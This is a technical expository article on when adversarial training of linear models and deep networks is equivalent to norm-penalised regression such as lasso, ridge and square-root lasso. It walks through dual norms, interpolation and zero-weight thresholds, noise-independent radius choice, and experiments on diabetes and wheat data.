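# When adversarial training amounts to a norm penalty: linear models, kernels and deep networks

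## Adversarial training, dual norms and what "equivalent to a penalty" can mean

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm to its predictions. It minimises the average loss after moving each training input, within a fixed radius, to the point where the loss is highest. It is best known from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Its mathematics comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up in the worst case, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

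Statisticians have long restrained models by penalising the size of their weights. Adversarial training is closely related to this method for linear models. One can solve the worst case by hand, and a norm of the weights then appears in the loss, much as it does in lasso and ridge regression, two standard forms of penalised least squares. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) extended the idea to deep networks in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, where the penalty applies to the network's derivatives and not directly to its weights. Researchers in both areas call adversarial training "equivalent" to a penalty, but they do not always mean the same thing.

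### The min-max objective

Write L(w; x, y) for the loss of a model with weights w on an input x with label y, and let there be n training examples. Adversarial training with perturbation radius ε solves

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), each maximum running over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard for neural networks, with an expectation over the data distribution in place of the average over examples. The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the worst allowed perturbation of one example while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. If some w brings the objective close to zero, no allowed perturbation of a training input can raise the loss by much.

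For a deep network, nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of the perturbation. In practice, people approximate it with a projected gradient attack, which repeatedly steps up the gradient of the loss and projects back into the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as evidence that the attack comes near the true maximum, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. So for deep networks, though not for linear models, a theorem about the exact min-max objective and a theorem about training against a particular attack describe different problems.

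### The worst perturbation of a linear function

The norm in the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε determines which changes count as small. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and its ball of radius ε is round. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Its ball is a cube, so every coordinate may change by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values.

Moving the input of a linear model from x to x + δ changes its output from w·x to w·x + w·δ, so all that matters about the perturbation is the number w·δ. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is by definition the largest value of w·z over all z of norm at most 1. Every δ in the ball of radius ε is ε times such a z. Hence

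max of w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε = ε‖w‖∗.

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This follows from Hölder's inequality, w·z ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖z‖_p, because for each w some nonzero z makes the two sides equal. The ℓ2 norm is therefore its own dual, and ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other.

The ℓ∞ case can be solved directly, with little need for the inequality. Each coordinate of δ can be set independently, and the best setting is ε times the sign of the matching weight. Coordinate j then contributes ε|wⱼ|, so the total is ε‖w‖₁. Under ℓ2, the best δ of a fixed length points along w, so the maximiser is εw/‖w‖₂. Roth and colleagues derive both maximisers, and a general formula for other values of p, in an appendix.

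Take w = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1. Under ℓ2 the worst perturbation is about (0.095, −0.032), which raises the output by 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316. Under ℓ∞ it is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the output by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. Reversing either perturbation lowers the output by the same amount. The gap between the norms is modest with two weights but grows with dimension. For d weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, which is a factor of about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 numbers), so a radius means very little unless its norm is also given.

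A perturbation can move the output of a linear model to any value between w·x − ε‖w‖∗ and w·x + ε‖w‖∗. A convex loss on this interval is highest at one of the two ends, so the inner maximisation is no longer needed. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove this for general convex losses in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. In regression, the worst end is the one farther from the target, so with the squared loss, ε‖w‖∗ is added to the absolute residual before squaring. In classification with labels ±1, the worst end is the one that most reduces the score for the correct label.

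Either way, the dual norm appears inside each example's loss, whereas a penalty in the usual sense is a separate term added to the loss. Most of the dispute about equivalence concerns whether one can move the norm outside the loss, and what one must give up to do so.

### Lasso, ridge and the Jacobian

Lasso minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖w‖₁ over the weights w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its solutions tend to be sparse, with many weights exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared residual instead, which shrinks the weights towards zero but usually makes none of them exactly zero.

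Lasso and ridge both add a penalty that depends on the model but not on how well it fits each example. Adversarial training resembles them only loosely. By duality, ℓ∞ perturbations bring in the ℓ1 norm, as in lasso, and ℓ2 perturbations bring in the ℓ2 norm, as in ridge. But Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the loss and the regularising term do not separate in adversarial training. Ridge also squares its norm, whereas the dual norm in adversarial training is not squared.

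A deep classifier has no single weight vector to put in the formula, so the Jacobian J(x) takes its place. This is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input at the point x. For a linear model with one output, J(x) is w at every x. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged (the unit is "on") and replace a negative one by zero (the unit is "off"). For a fixed on/off pattern, such a network is a chain of matrix multiplications with some constants added, so its output is exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one on/off pattern. If x and x + δ lie in the same region, then f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ exactly, where f is the vector of outputs. If x + δ lies in a different region, the equation is only an approximation.

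The Jacobian changes from region to region, so a penalty on it at the training points depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Roth and colleagues prove their operator-norm theorem for a penalty of this sort, with radii so small that the whole ball around x stays in one region.

### Four claims under one word

The strongest claim is that the two objectives are the same function, meaning that for every weight vector w, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the penalty. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, reserve the word "equivalent" for this. They require equality for every weight vector and every vector of residuals, so that it cannot hold only because of a particular data set.

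Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved an identity of this kind in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. Their perturbation can shift each feature's column in the data matrix X by a vector of ℓ2 length at most c, unlike the per-example perturbation defined above. With error measured by the unsquared length of the residual vector, the worst case is ‖y − Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₁ for every w.

To prove such an identity, one first bounds the loss under every allowed perturbation, which here follows from the triangle inequality, and then finds an allowed perturbation that reaches the bound. Xu and colleagues do the second step by shifting every column along the current residual, with a sign that depends on the column's weight. To refute the identity, it is enough to find one weight vector and one data set at which the two sides differ. Experiments are of little use here, since a close approximation looks the same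 as an exact identity. Where the identity holds, the radius and the penalty strength are the same number, and gradient descent takes the same steps on both objectives.

A weaker claim is that the two objectives have *the same minimiser* when the penalty strength λ is chosen to match the radius, even if the objectives themselves differ. For example, take one weight and two data points, with inputs 1 and 0 and targets 2 and 1, and let c = 0.6. By the identity of Xu and colleagues, the worst-case error is √((2 − w)² + 1) + 0.6|w|, which is smallest at w = 1.25. If we square the error term, as lasso does, and minimise (2 − w)² + 1 + 1.5|w|, the minimum is again at w = 1.25, although the two functions take different values there (2.0 and about 3.44) and nearly everywhere else. The matching strength, 1.5, is twice the length of the residual vector at the solution (1.25) times c. If the residual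 is not zero, the same rule holds for any number of weights, because multiplying the optimality condition of the unsquared problem by twice the residual length gives the condition for the squared one. The matching λ therefore depends on the data, and we know it only after solving the problem.

Xu and colleagues remark that the squared and unsquared versions coincide up to a change of the regularisation coefficient, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver mention the difference only in a footnote. A recent textbook, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), goes from the robust problem to the unsquared penalty and then to lasso. It calls both steps "equivalent", though only the first preserves the objective's values. Using the same word for both is harmless if one only wants the fitted weights.

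To show that the adversarial and penalised problems share a minimiser, one can prove that their optimality conditions agree or, for a given data set, solve both over a fine grid of strengths and find a matching λ for each ε. They need not share one even when the penalty looks right. Bertsimas and Copenhaver construct examples in which the worst-case problem and its natural penalised counterpart have no solution in common at any radius or penalty strength. The claim also covers only models trained to the optimum. If a network has many local minima, or if training stops early, the two problems can lead to different weights even when their minimisers are the same.

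In claims of the third type, the objectives *agree to first order in ε*. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. Moving x by a small δ changes the loss by about g·δ, which is linear in δ, so the result for linear functions applies and the largest increase is about ε‖g‖∗. For a smooth loss, the error of this estimate shrinks like ε². Adversarial training at a small radius is then approximately ordinary training plus an input-gradient penalty. For ℓ∞ perturbations, g·δ is largest at δ = ε sign(g), which is the single step taken by the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues observe that linearising the inner problem leads to training on these one-step examples.

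Whether the radius is small enough for the first-order approximation depends on the residual. For w = (3, −1) again, with ℓ∞ radius 0.1 and the squared loss, the worst perturbation of an example with residual 1 raises the loss from 1 to 1.96, and the first-order estimate is 1.8. For an example with residual 0.1, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.25, but the estimate is 0.09. The approximation is decent where the model fits badly and poor where it fits well, and training produces more and more examples that the model fits well.

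Supporting a first-order claim therefore requires both a bound on the remainder and a measurement at the radius in use. The measurements for deep networks are mixed. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient was negative, which a first-order approximation rules out, and the overall correlation with the gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. Roth and colleagues found that after adversarial training, a network's last hidden layer stayed close to its linear approximation out to the training radius, unlike the same network after standard training. These results need not conflict, since the loss can curve even where the layers beneath it are linear. They suggest that the quality of the approximation depends on how the network was trained as well as on ε.

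The weakest claim is that the trained models *behave alike*. The evidence for it is experimental, and how convincing it is depends on the comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues applied ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, and plotted the coefficients over a range of attack and penalty strengths. The two sets of curves are almost indistinguishable, even at strengths where their proof that the two methods share a minimiser does not apply.

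The weights of deep networks are hard to compare directly, so Roth and colleagues compared accuracy under attack across a range of radii, together with the singular values of the Jacobian. They set the penalty strength, the one free parameter, so that the penalised and the adversarially trained networks had equal accuracy on clean images. They had therefore not tuned for the match they then found in accuracy under attack. They also trained networks with a cruder penalty, on the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of each layer's weight matrix, and these gained little robustness. Without this control, similar curves might mean only that any reasonable penalty helps. The finding is still limited to the architectures, data and attacks they tried, since two models that match in every reported test can differ under an untested attack.

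## Linear regression with a separate perturbation for each example

For linear regression with the squared loss, one can see exactly how far adversarial training departs from lasso and ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues study perturbations that move each training input separately, by up to ε. Under some conditions, the adversarially trained weights are also a lasso or ridge solution. When ε is small, however, adversarial training can fit the training data exactly, which lasso and ridge do only in the limit of zero penalty.

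### The objective and its cross term

Write rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ for the residual of example i. The worst perturbation adds ε‖w‖∗ to its absolute value, so adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)².

Each bracket is a non-negative convex function of w, so the objective is convex and every local minimum is global. Ribeiro and colleagues minimised it with CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) later proposed solvers tailored to the problem.

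Multiplying out the square gives

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖∗².

The first term is ordinary least squares. The last is an additive penalty, which for ℓ2 perturbations is exactly the ridge penalty with strength ε². The middle term, the cross term, multiplies the norm of the weights by the mean absolute residual. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, write out the same expansion for ℓ∞ perturbations and note that the ε² term is of higher order if the radius shrinks as n grows, so the cross term provides most of the regularisation at small radii.

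The cross term depends on the residuals as well as the weights. For a single weight w = 1 and a single example with x = 1, adversarial training adds ε² to the loss when y = 1 (residual 0) and 4ε + ε² when y = 3 (residual 2). No function of w alone can give both values, so the adversarial objective is not exactly equal to least squares plus a norm penalty. It is closer to least squares with a norm penalty whose strength, 2ε times the mean absolute residual, falls as the fit improves.

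### When the solution is also a lasso or ridge solution

The two problems can still share a minimiser. If the mean absolute residual does not vary with w near the solution, the cross term is an ordinary norm penalty there. Ribeiro and colleagues give a condition under which this happens.

Let ŵ be the adversarially trained weights and let sᵢ be the sign, +1 or −1, of the residual of example i at ŵ. Suppose that no residual is exactly zero and that Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ = 0. Small changes to w leave the signs as they are, so near ŵ

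(1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ.

The part that involves w has dropped out. Call the remaining constant a. Near ŵ, the adversarial objective then equals

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2εa‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗².

This new function is convex for all w, because a is a mean absolute residual and so is positive. Since ŵ minimises it locally, ŵ minimises it globally. (Ribeiro and colleagues prove the same thing by comparing subgradients, the generalisation of gradients to functions with kinks.)

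The penalty is now an increasing function of the norm alone, and comparing derivatives at ŵ gives the matching strengths. For ℓ∞ perturbations, ŵ solves lasso with

λ = 2ε(a + ε‖ŵ‖₁).

For ℓ2 perturbations and non-zero ŵ, it solves ridge regression with

λ = ε² + εa/‖ŵ‖₂.

Both formulas contain ŵ, so they cannot convert a radius into a penalty strength until ŵ is known. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the map between radius and penalty strength has no closed form.

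The condition on the signs is hard to check before training, so their Proposition 4 replaces it with three simpler ones. The inputs must be centred, meaning that each feature averages to zero over the training set, the targets must be positive, and the weights must be small enough that ‖ŵ‖∗ < yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ for every example. By Hölder's inequality, |ŵ·xᵢ| ≤ ‖ŵ‖∗‖xᵢ‖ < yᵢ, so every prediction is below its target and every sᵢ is +1. Then Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ = 0 by centring, and a is the average target.

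These conditions are narrow. If a linear model has no intercept and is fitted to centred inputs, its predictions average to zero. The proposition covers the case where such a model under-predicts every example. Most people would fit an intercept or centre the targets as well. The residuals then have both signs unless the fit is perfect, so the proposition no longer applies.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an approximate result for that more usual case. Suppose the inputs come from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, so that x and −x are equally likely. Flipping the signs of some inputs does not change their distribution, so the average of sᵢxᵢ should tend to zero as n grows. The two problems should then have approximately the same solution.

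This step is less secure than the proposition. It treats the signs as independent of the inputs, but they come from the residuals, which are correlated with the inputs when the model is regularised. If ŵ is noticeably smaller than the weights that generated the data, the average of sᵢxᵢ may not vanish, however large n is. For Gaussian inputs, the leftover term points in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary loss, so it changes the matching penalty strength but preserves the match. This is one way to see why Gaussian data has an effective ridge parameter. I would not expect the same alignment for symmetric inputs in general.

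### The Diabetes paths

The clearest evidence that the solutions stay close outside the proven conditions comes from comparing their coefficient curves, or regularisation paths, on data from 442 diabetes patients. The ten features are age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the target is a measure of disease progression a year later.

Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the coefficients for lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training against ‖ŵ‖₁, so the two sets of curves can be compared without knowing which λ corresponds to which ε. Both methods set coefficients exactly to zero, and features enter the model in much the same way. The targets are positive and the inputs normalised, so the proof covers the part of the path where no prediction is larger in magnitude than its target, but the match does not break down beyond it. The dataset has only ten features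 and hundreds of patients, which makes this an easy setting and weak evidence about data with more features than examples.

Ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training also have similar paths, except at strong regularisation. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, fitted both over a grid of 200 strengths. The ridge coefficients decayed slowly towards zero, whereas the adversarially trained coefficients all collapsed to zero at a radius of about 10^−0.5, or 0.32. The paths differ because λ = ε² + εa/‖ŵ‖₂, so the matching λ goes to infinity as ŵ approaches zero, and the long tail of the ridge path corresponds to a short range of radii.

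### The radius at which every weight is zero

The collapse happens at a radius that one can compute directly from the data. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y the vector of targets. Proposition 3 of Ribeiro and colleagues states that w = 0 minimises the adversarial objective if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the perturbations.

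To prove it, start at w = 0 and take a small step of size t in some direction v. To first order in t, the objective changes by

(2t/n) × (ε‖v‖∗‖y‖₁ − v·Xᵀy).

The first part is the increase in the objective from having a non-zero norm, and the second is the decrease from a better fit. Because the objective is convex, zero minimises it exactly when no direction makes this change negative. The largest value of v·Xᵀy over all v with ‖v‖∗ ≤ 1 is ‖Xᵀy‖, since the dual of the dual norm is the original norm. So zero is a minimiser exactly when ε‖y‖₁ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖.

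For ℓ∞ perturbations, the numerator is the largest absolute value of Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ over the features j. The lasso solution is also zero once λ reaches a cut-off, which is 2/n times the same quantity. Ridge regression weights are non-zero at every finite λ unless Xᵀy = 0. Multiplying all the targets by ten multiplies the lasso cut-off by ten but leaves the adversarial cut-off unchanged, because the radius is measured in the units of the inputs.

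### The radius below which the model fits the data exactly

When there are more weights than examples and X has full row rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗. Ribeiro and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this interpolator is a solution of adversarial training for every radius up to some positive threshold ε̄, and not beyond.

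The threshold comes from a dual problem, which assigns a number αᵢ to each training example:

maximise α·y over all α with ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

By duality, the maximum equals the norm N of the minimum-norm interpolator. If α̂ is the maximiser and A is its largest absolute entry, then ε̄ = 1/(nA). Each α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as the target yᵢ changes.

Half of the proof shows that nothing beats the interpolator when ε ≤ ε̄. For any w with residuals r, we have y = Xw + r, so

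N = α̂·y = (Xᵀα̂)·w + α̂·r ≤ ‖w‖∗ + A Σᵢ|rᵢ| = ‖w‖∗ + m/ε̄,

where m is the mean absolute residual. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the adversarial objective at w is at least (m + ε‖w‖∗)². If ε ≤ ε̄, then m ≥ εm/ε̄, and therefore

m + ε‖w‖∗ ≥ ε(m/ε̄ + ‖w‖∗) ≥ εN.

The objective at w is thus at least ε²N². The interpolator has no residuals and norm N, so it reaches exactly this value.

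The other half shows that the interpolator stops being optimal above ε̄. Suppose we allow a small residual t on the example whose dual variable has the largest absolute value, A, with the sign of the residual chosen to lower the norm. If the dual solution is unique, the norm falls from N to about N − At. The cross term rises by about 2εNt/n, while the ε² term falls by about 2ε²NAt. The decrease is larger than the increase exactly when ε exceeds 1/(nA), which equals ε̄.

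The same calculation shows why lasso and ridge behave differently from adversarial training. In adversarial training, the cross term makes a small residual of size t increase the loss in proportion to t. In lasso and ridge, the residual adds only t²/n to the loss, while the reduction in the penalty is still proportional to t. Giving up the exact fit therefore lowers the objective for any positive λ. Ridge regression approaches the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero but does not reach it at any positive λ. Lasso approaches the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator in the same way, at least for a standard algorithm, since its solution may not be unique when there are more weights than examples.

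Computing ε̄ requires solving the dual problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also give looser bounds that depend only on the singular values of X. For ℓ∞ perturbations and d weights, nε̄ lies between the smallest singular value divided by √d and the largest multiplied by √d. These bounds are far apart when d is large.

Between the thresholds, adversarial training can fit some examples exactly and leave residuals on others. This happens with ℓ2 perturbations on a data set of two examples, the input (1, 0) with target 0.6 and the input (0, 0.6) with target 0.98. Here ε̄ is about 0.32 and the zero threshold is about 0.53. At ε = 0.5 the solution is w = (0.6, 0.8), which fits the first example exactly and misses the second by 0.5. No ridge penalty gives this solution, because any positive λ shrinks the first weight below 0.6, and λ = 0 makes the second weight about 1.63. The matching results of the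 previous subsections assume that no residual is zero, and this data set shows that the assumption is needed.

### One example, one weight

The abrupt change is easiest to see with a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a single weight. The adversarial objective is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Its minimum must lie between 0 and 1, where the quantity inside the square is

1 − w + εw = 1 − (1 − ε)w.

This is a straight line in w. If ε < 1, it slopes downwards and the minimum is at w = 1. If ε > 1, it slopes upwards and the minimum is at w = 0. At ε = 1 the line is flat and every w from 0 to 1 is a solution. So as the radius ε grows, the fitted weight stays at 1 until ε reaches 1, then jumps to 0.

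Ridge regression on the same example minimises (1 − w)² + λw², which gives w = 1/(1 + λ). This falls smoothly from 1 as λ grows and never reaches 0. Lasso gives w = 1 − λ/2 until λ = 2 and w = 0 afterwards. Like ridge, it moves away from w = 1 as soon as λ is positive.

| Method | Solution for x = 1, y = 1 | Exact fit | Zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 if ε < 1, 0 if ε > 1 | For all ε up to 1 | For all ε from 1 |
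| Ridge | 1/(1 + λ) | Only at λ = 0 | Never |
| Lasso | 1 − λ/2, or 0 if λ ≥ 2 | Only at λ = 0 | For all λ from 2 |

With one example, the interpolation threshold and the zero threshold are both ‖x‖, so no range of perturbation sizes gives an intermediate fit. This holds for any number of input features. In their 2022 preprint, Ribeiro and colleagues observe that under ℓ2 perturbations any part of w perpendicular to x raises the norm without improving the fit, so the problem reduces to one dimension along x. With many examples, the two thresholds usually differ, and as the perturbation size grows, the solution passes through intermediate fits before reaching zero.

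### The transition in experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues checked the interpolation threshold on five random draws of synthetic data, each with n = 60 examples and 200 features. The inputs were independent Gaussians, and the targets were a linear function of the inputs plus noise. As the penalty was reduced, the training error of ridge and lasso fell gradually. The training error of adversarial training, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, dropped abruptly to the limit of numerical precision at the value of ε̄ that the theorem predicts.

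The same transition appeared in four other settings. In the first, the features were noisy copies of a single hidden variable. The second used random Fourier features of the Diabetes inputs, which amount to an untrained one-layer network with a trained linear output. The third used the wheat data described below, and in the fourth, a fixed random matrix S projected the inputs before the regression. The attack in the fourth setting changes the original input x, not the projection Sx, so the norm in the objective becomes ‖Sᵀw‖∗. This is the norm of the gradient of the output with respect to the attacked input, and in plain linear regression that gradient is w itself.

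The minimum-norm interpolator is a solution of adversarial training with a positive radius, but the resulting bound on its robustness to a given attack depends only on its norm. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap between its root-mean-squared errors on new data with and without an attack of radius ε_test by ε_test/ε̄ times the root of the adversarial training error at the threshold ε̄. Because the model fits the training data exactly, that root is ε̄‖ŵ‖∗, so ε̄ cancels and the bound is ε_test‖ŵ‖∗. A larger threshold improves the bound only to the extent that it goes with a smaller norm.

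In their experiments, the interpolators became more robust as they added features. This result depends on training and testing with the same kind of perturbation. For a minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator under ℓ∞ attack, the corresponding bound has an extra factor of √d, and earlier work had shown that adding features can make such models more vulnerable.

### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

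So far we have treated the radius as given. To predict well, one must choose it, and here adversarial training has an advantage over lasso. Suppose that y = Xw\* + e, where w\* is the true weight vector and e is random noise. We define the error of a fitted ŵ as (1/n)‖X(ŵ − w\*)‖₂², the average squared difference between its predictions and the noiseless targets on the training inputs.

The lasso penalty must be strong enough to outweigh chance correlations between the noise and the features. By a standard theorem, if λ > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, the error is at most 8λ‖w\*‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles the required λ, so one must know or estimate the size of the noise to choose λ.

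Theorem 2 of Ribeiro and colleagues is the counterpart for ℓ∞ adversarial training. It requires

ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞ / ‖e‖₁,

and the error is then at most

8ε‖w\*‖₁ × (‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖w\*‖₁).

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition, so the required radius does not change. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and inputs with entries no larger than M, the numerator divided by n is at most of order Mσ√(log d / n) with high probability, and the denominator divided by n is close to σ√(2/π). The σ cancels, so a radius proportional to M√(log d / n) is enough, whereas lasso needs a λ proportional to Mσ√(log d / n).

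The cross term acts like a lasso penalty of strength 2ε × (mean absolute residual). For a reasonable fit, the mean absolute residual estimates the size of the noise, so the penalty scales with the noise automatically. Square-root lasso, which replaces the mean squared residual in lasso with its square root, has the same property.

This has a small drawback when the noise is weak. The lasso bound shrinks to zero with σ if one shrinks λ accordingly, but the adversarial bound contains the term 80ε²‖w\*‖₁², which does not depend on the noise. For a fixed amount of noise, this term falls like log d / n and the bound's other term like √(log d / n), so it is negligible for large n, but it can dominate when the targets are almost noiseless.

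With independent Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the radius recommended for prediction is above the interpolation threshold when n is large enough. If the model fits the noisy targets exactly, then Xŵ = y and its error is the average squared noise, which is about σ² however large n is. By the theorem, the error at the recommended radius shrinks with n, so for large enough n, adversarial training at that radius does not interpolate the data.

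Xie and Huo proved a faster rate for ℓ∞ adversarial training under stronger assumptions. They assume that only s of the true weights are non-zero and that X satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition, which prevents X from mapping weight vectors concentrated on a few coordinates close to zero. The error is then of order s log d / n, whereas the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues shrinks only as 1/√n. Up to a logarithmic factor, no estimator can do better in the worst case over all weight vectors with s non-zero entries. Lasso and square-root lasso reach the same rate.

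Their radius is explicit, about 5.5 × √(log d / n) for features scaled to have a mean square of at most 1, and again does not contain σ. The constant is large. With n = 60, d = 200 and inputs that are all +1 or −1, the formula gives a radius of about 1.6. For such inputs the zero threshold ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁ can never exceed 1, so adversarial training at this radius sets every weight to zero. Bringing the recommended radius below 1 would take about 160 examples. The theorem still holds in such cases, but its bound is too loose to be useful.

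### Predicting wheat traits from DNA

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on real data, the MAGIC wheat data set, which contains the genomes of 504 wheat lines and several measured traits. Each input feature records whether the DNA at one position differs from a reference genome. They predicted one continuous trait from random subsets of 1,000 to 16,000 positions, with 252 lines for training and 252 for testing, and repeated each experiment five times.

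Every method was first tuned by grid search. With 1,000 features, lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training clearly beat the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. With more features the three performed similarly, as did ridge, ℓ2 adversarial training and the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. The ℓ2 interpolator did better than the ℓ1 interpolator at 1,000 features but worse with more. The results give no reason to prefer adversarial training to lasso on accuracy alone when both are well tuned.

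In the more interesting test, the radius was set without tuning it to the noise. The true noise e is unknown, so a random Gaussian vector ξ took its place, giving ε = 0.5 × ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. The scale of ξ cancels, just as the scale of e does. Adversarial training with this radius performed comparably to lasso with a penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the training data and scoring on the rest).

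The radius still required some tuning. Its form comes from the theorem, but the theorem's constant of 3 proved too conservative, so the experiments used 0.5. With only one data set, it is unclear whether 0.5 would work elsewhere. Even so, a constant is easier to carry over to another problem than a penalty strength that changes with the noise.

Nor is the noise result peculiar to giving every example the same radius. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study a family of objectives of the form

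(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²,

where each example has its own budget tᵢ and the worst case runs over all budgets whose overall size stays within a limit. When that limit applies to the largest tᵢ, this is adversarial training as above. When it applies to the sum of the tᵢ², it is square-root lasso, up to a final squaring. They prove that across the whole family the radius can be set without knowing the noise level, that small radii give minimum-norm interpolation when there are more weights than examples, and that large radii give zero weights.

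## Linear regression with a perturbation budget shared across the data set

When each example has its own perturbation radius, the cross term in the worst-case loss multiplies the norm of the weights by the absolute residuals. If the adversary instead has one budget to divide among the examples, the worst-case loss is (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)², where RMSE is the root mean squared error, and the norm is a separate term in the sum being squared. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this sum is the objective of square-root lasso.

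### Dividing one budget

Give each example its own budget tᵢ, as Stefansson and colleagues do, and limit only the root mean square of these budgets:

(1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ² ≤ ε².

The adversary chooses the tᵢ to maximise (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)². Write RMSE for the root mean squared residual. By the triangle inequality,

√((1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²) ≤ RMSE + ‖w‖∗ √((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ²) ≤ RMSE + ε‖w‖∗.

The two sides are equal when each tᵢ is proportional to |rᵢ|, that is, when tᵢ = ε|rᵢ|/RMSE. (If every residual is zero, any division that spends the whole budget will do.) So the worst-case loss is exactly

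(RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)².

The table shows the loss for several ways of allocating the budget between two examples with residuals 3 and 1, when the dual norm is 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Perturbation sizes (residual 3, residual 1) | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (worst case for a per-example radius) | 7.25 |
| 0.707, 0 | 7.37 |
| 0.671, 0.224 (worst case for a shared budget) | 7.49 |

Putting the whole budget on the badly fitted example does better than an even split but worse than a 3 to 1 split. The limit applies to squared sizes, so a small perturbation of the second example uses almost none of the budget.

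The per-example radius is the stricter limit on the adversary. Every perturbation that respects it also respects the shared limit, so the shared worst case is never lower. The converse fails: with 100 examples, a shared budget lets the adversary move one example by 10ε if it leaves the other 99 alone. Expanding both squares shows that the two worst cases differ by

2ε‖w‖∗ × (RMSE − mean absolute residual),

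which is 0.24 in the example. The difference is zero only if the weights are zero or all residuals have the same size.

### Bounded columns and square-root lasso

The identity of Xu and colleagues for column perturbations leads to the same formula. Let r be the vector of residuals and let column j shift by a vector δⱼ of ℓ2 length at most cⱼ. The perturbed residuals are r − Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ, and the triangle inequality gives

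‖r − Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ |wⱼ|‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

To reach the bound, let u be the unit vector r/‖r‖₂, or any unit vector if r is zero, and set δⱼ = −cⱼ sign(wⱼ)u. The perturbed residual vector is then (‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|)u, and its length equals the bound. With the same limit c for every column, the worst case is ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

Dividing by √n turns this into RMSE + (c/√n)‖w‖₁, so a column limit of c corresponds to a shared budget with ε = c/√n. Ribeiro and colleagues state the match without the factor of √n. The worst-case perturbations are also the same. The column shifts above move every coordinate of example i by at most c|rᵢ|/‖r‖₂, which equals ε|rᵢ|/RMSE, the share of the budget that example i received before.

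The column model suits different errors from those that adversarial training guards against. Xu and colleagues have in mind features from a noisy pre-processing step, where the size of the noise in each feature is roughly known. The row model better describes an attacker who alters a single input at test time.

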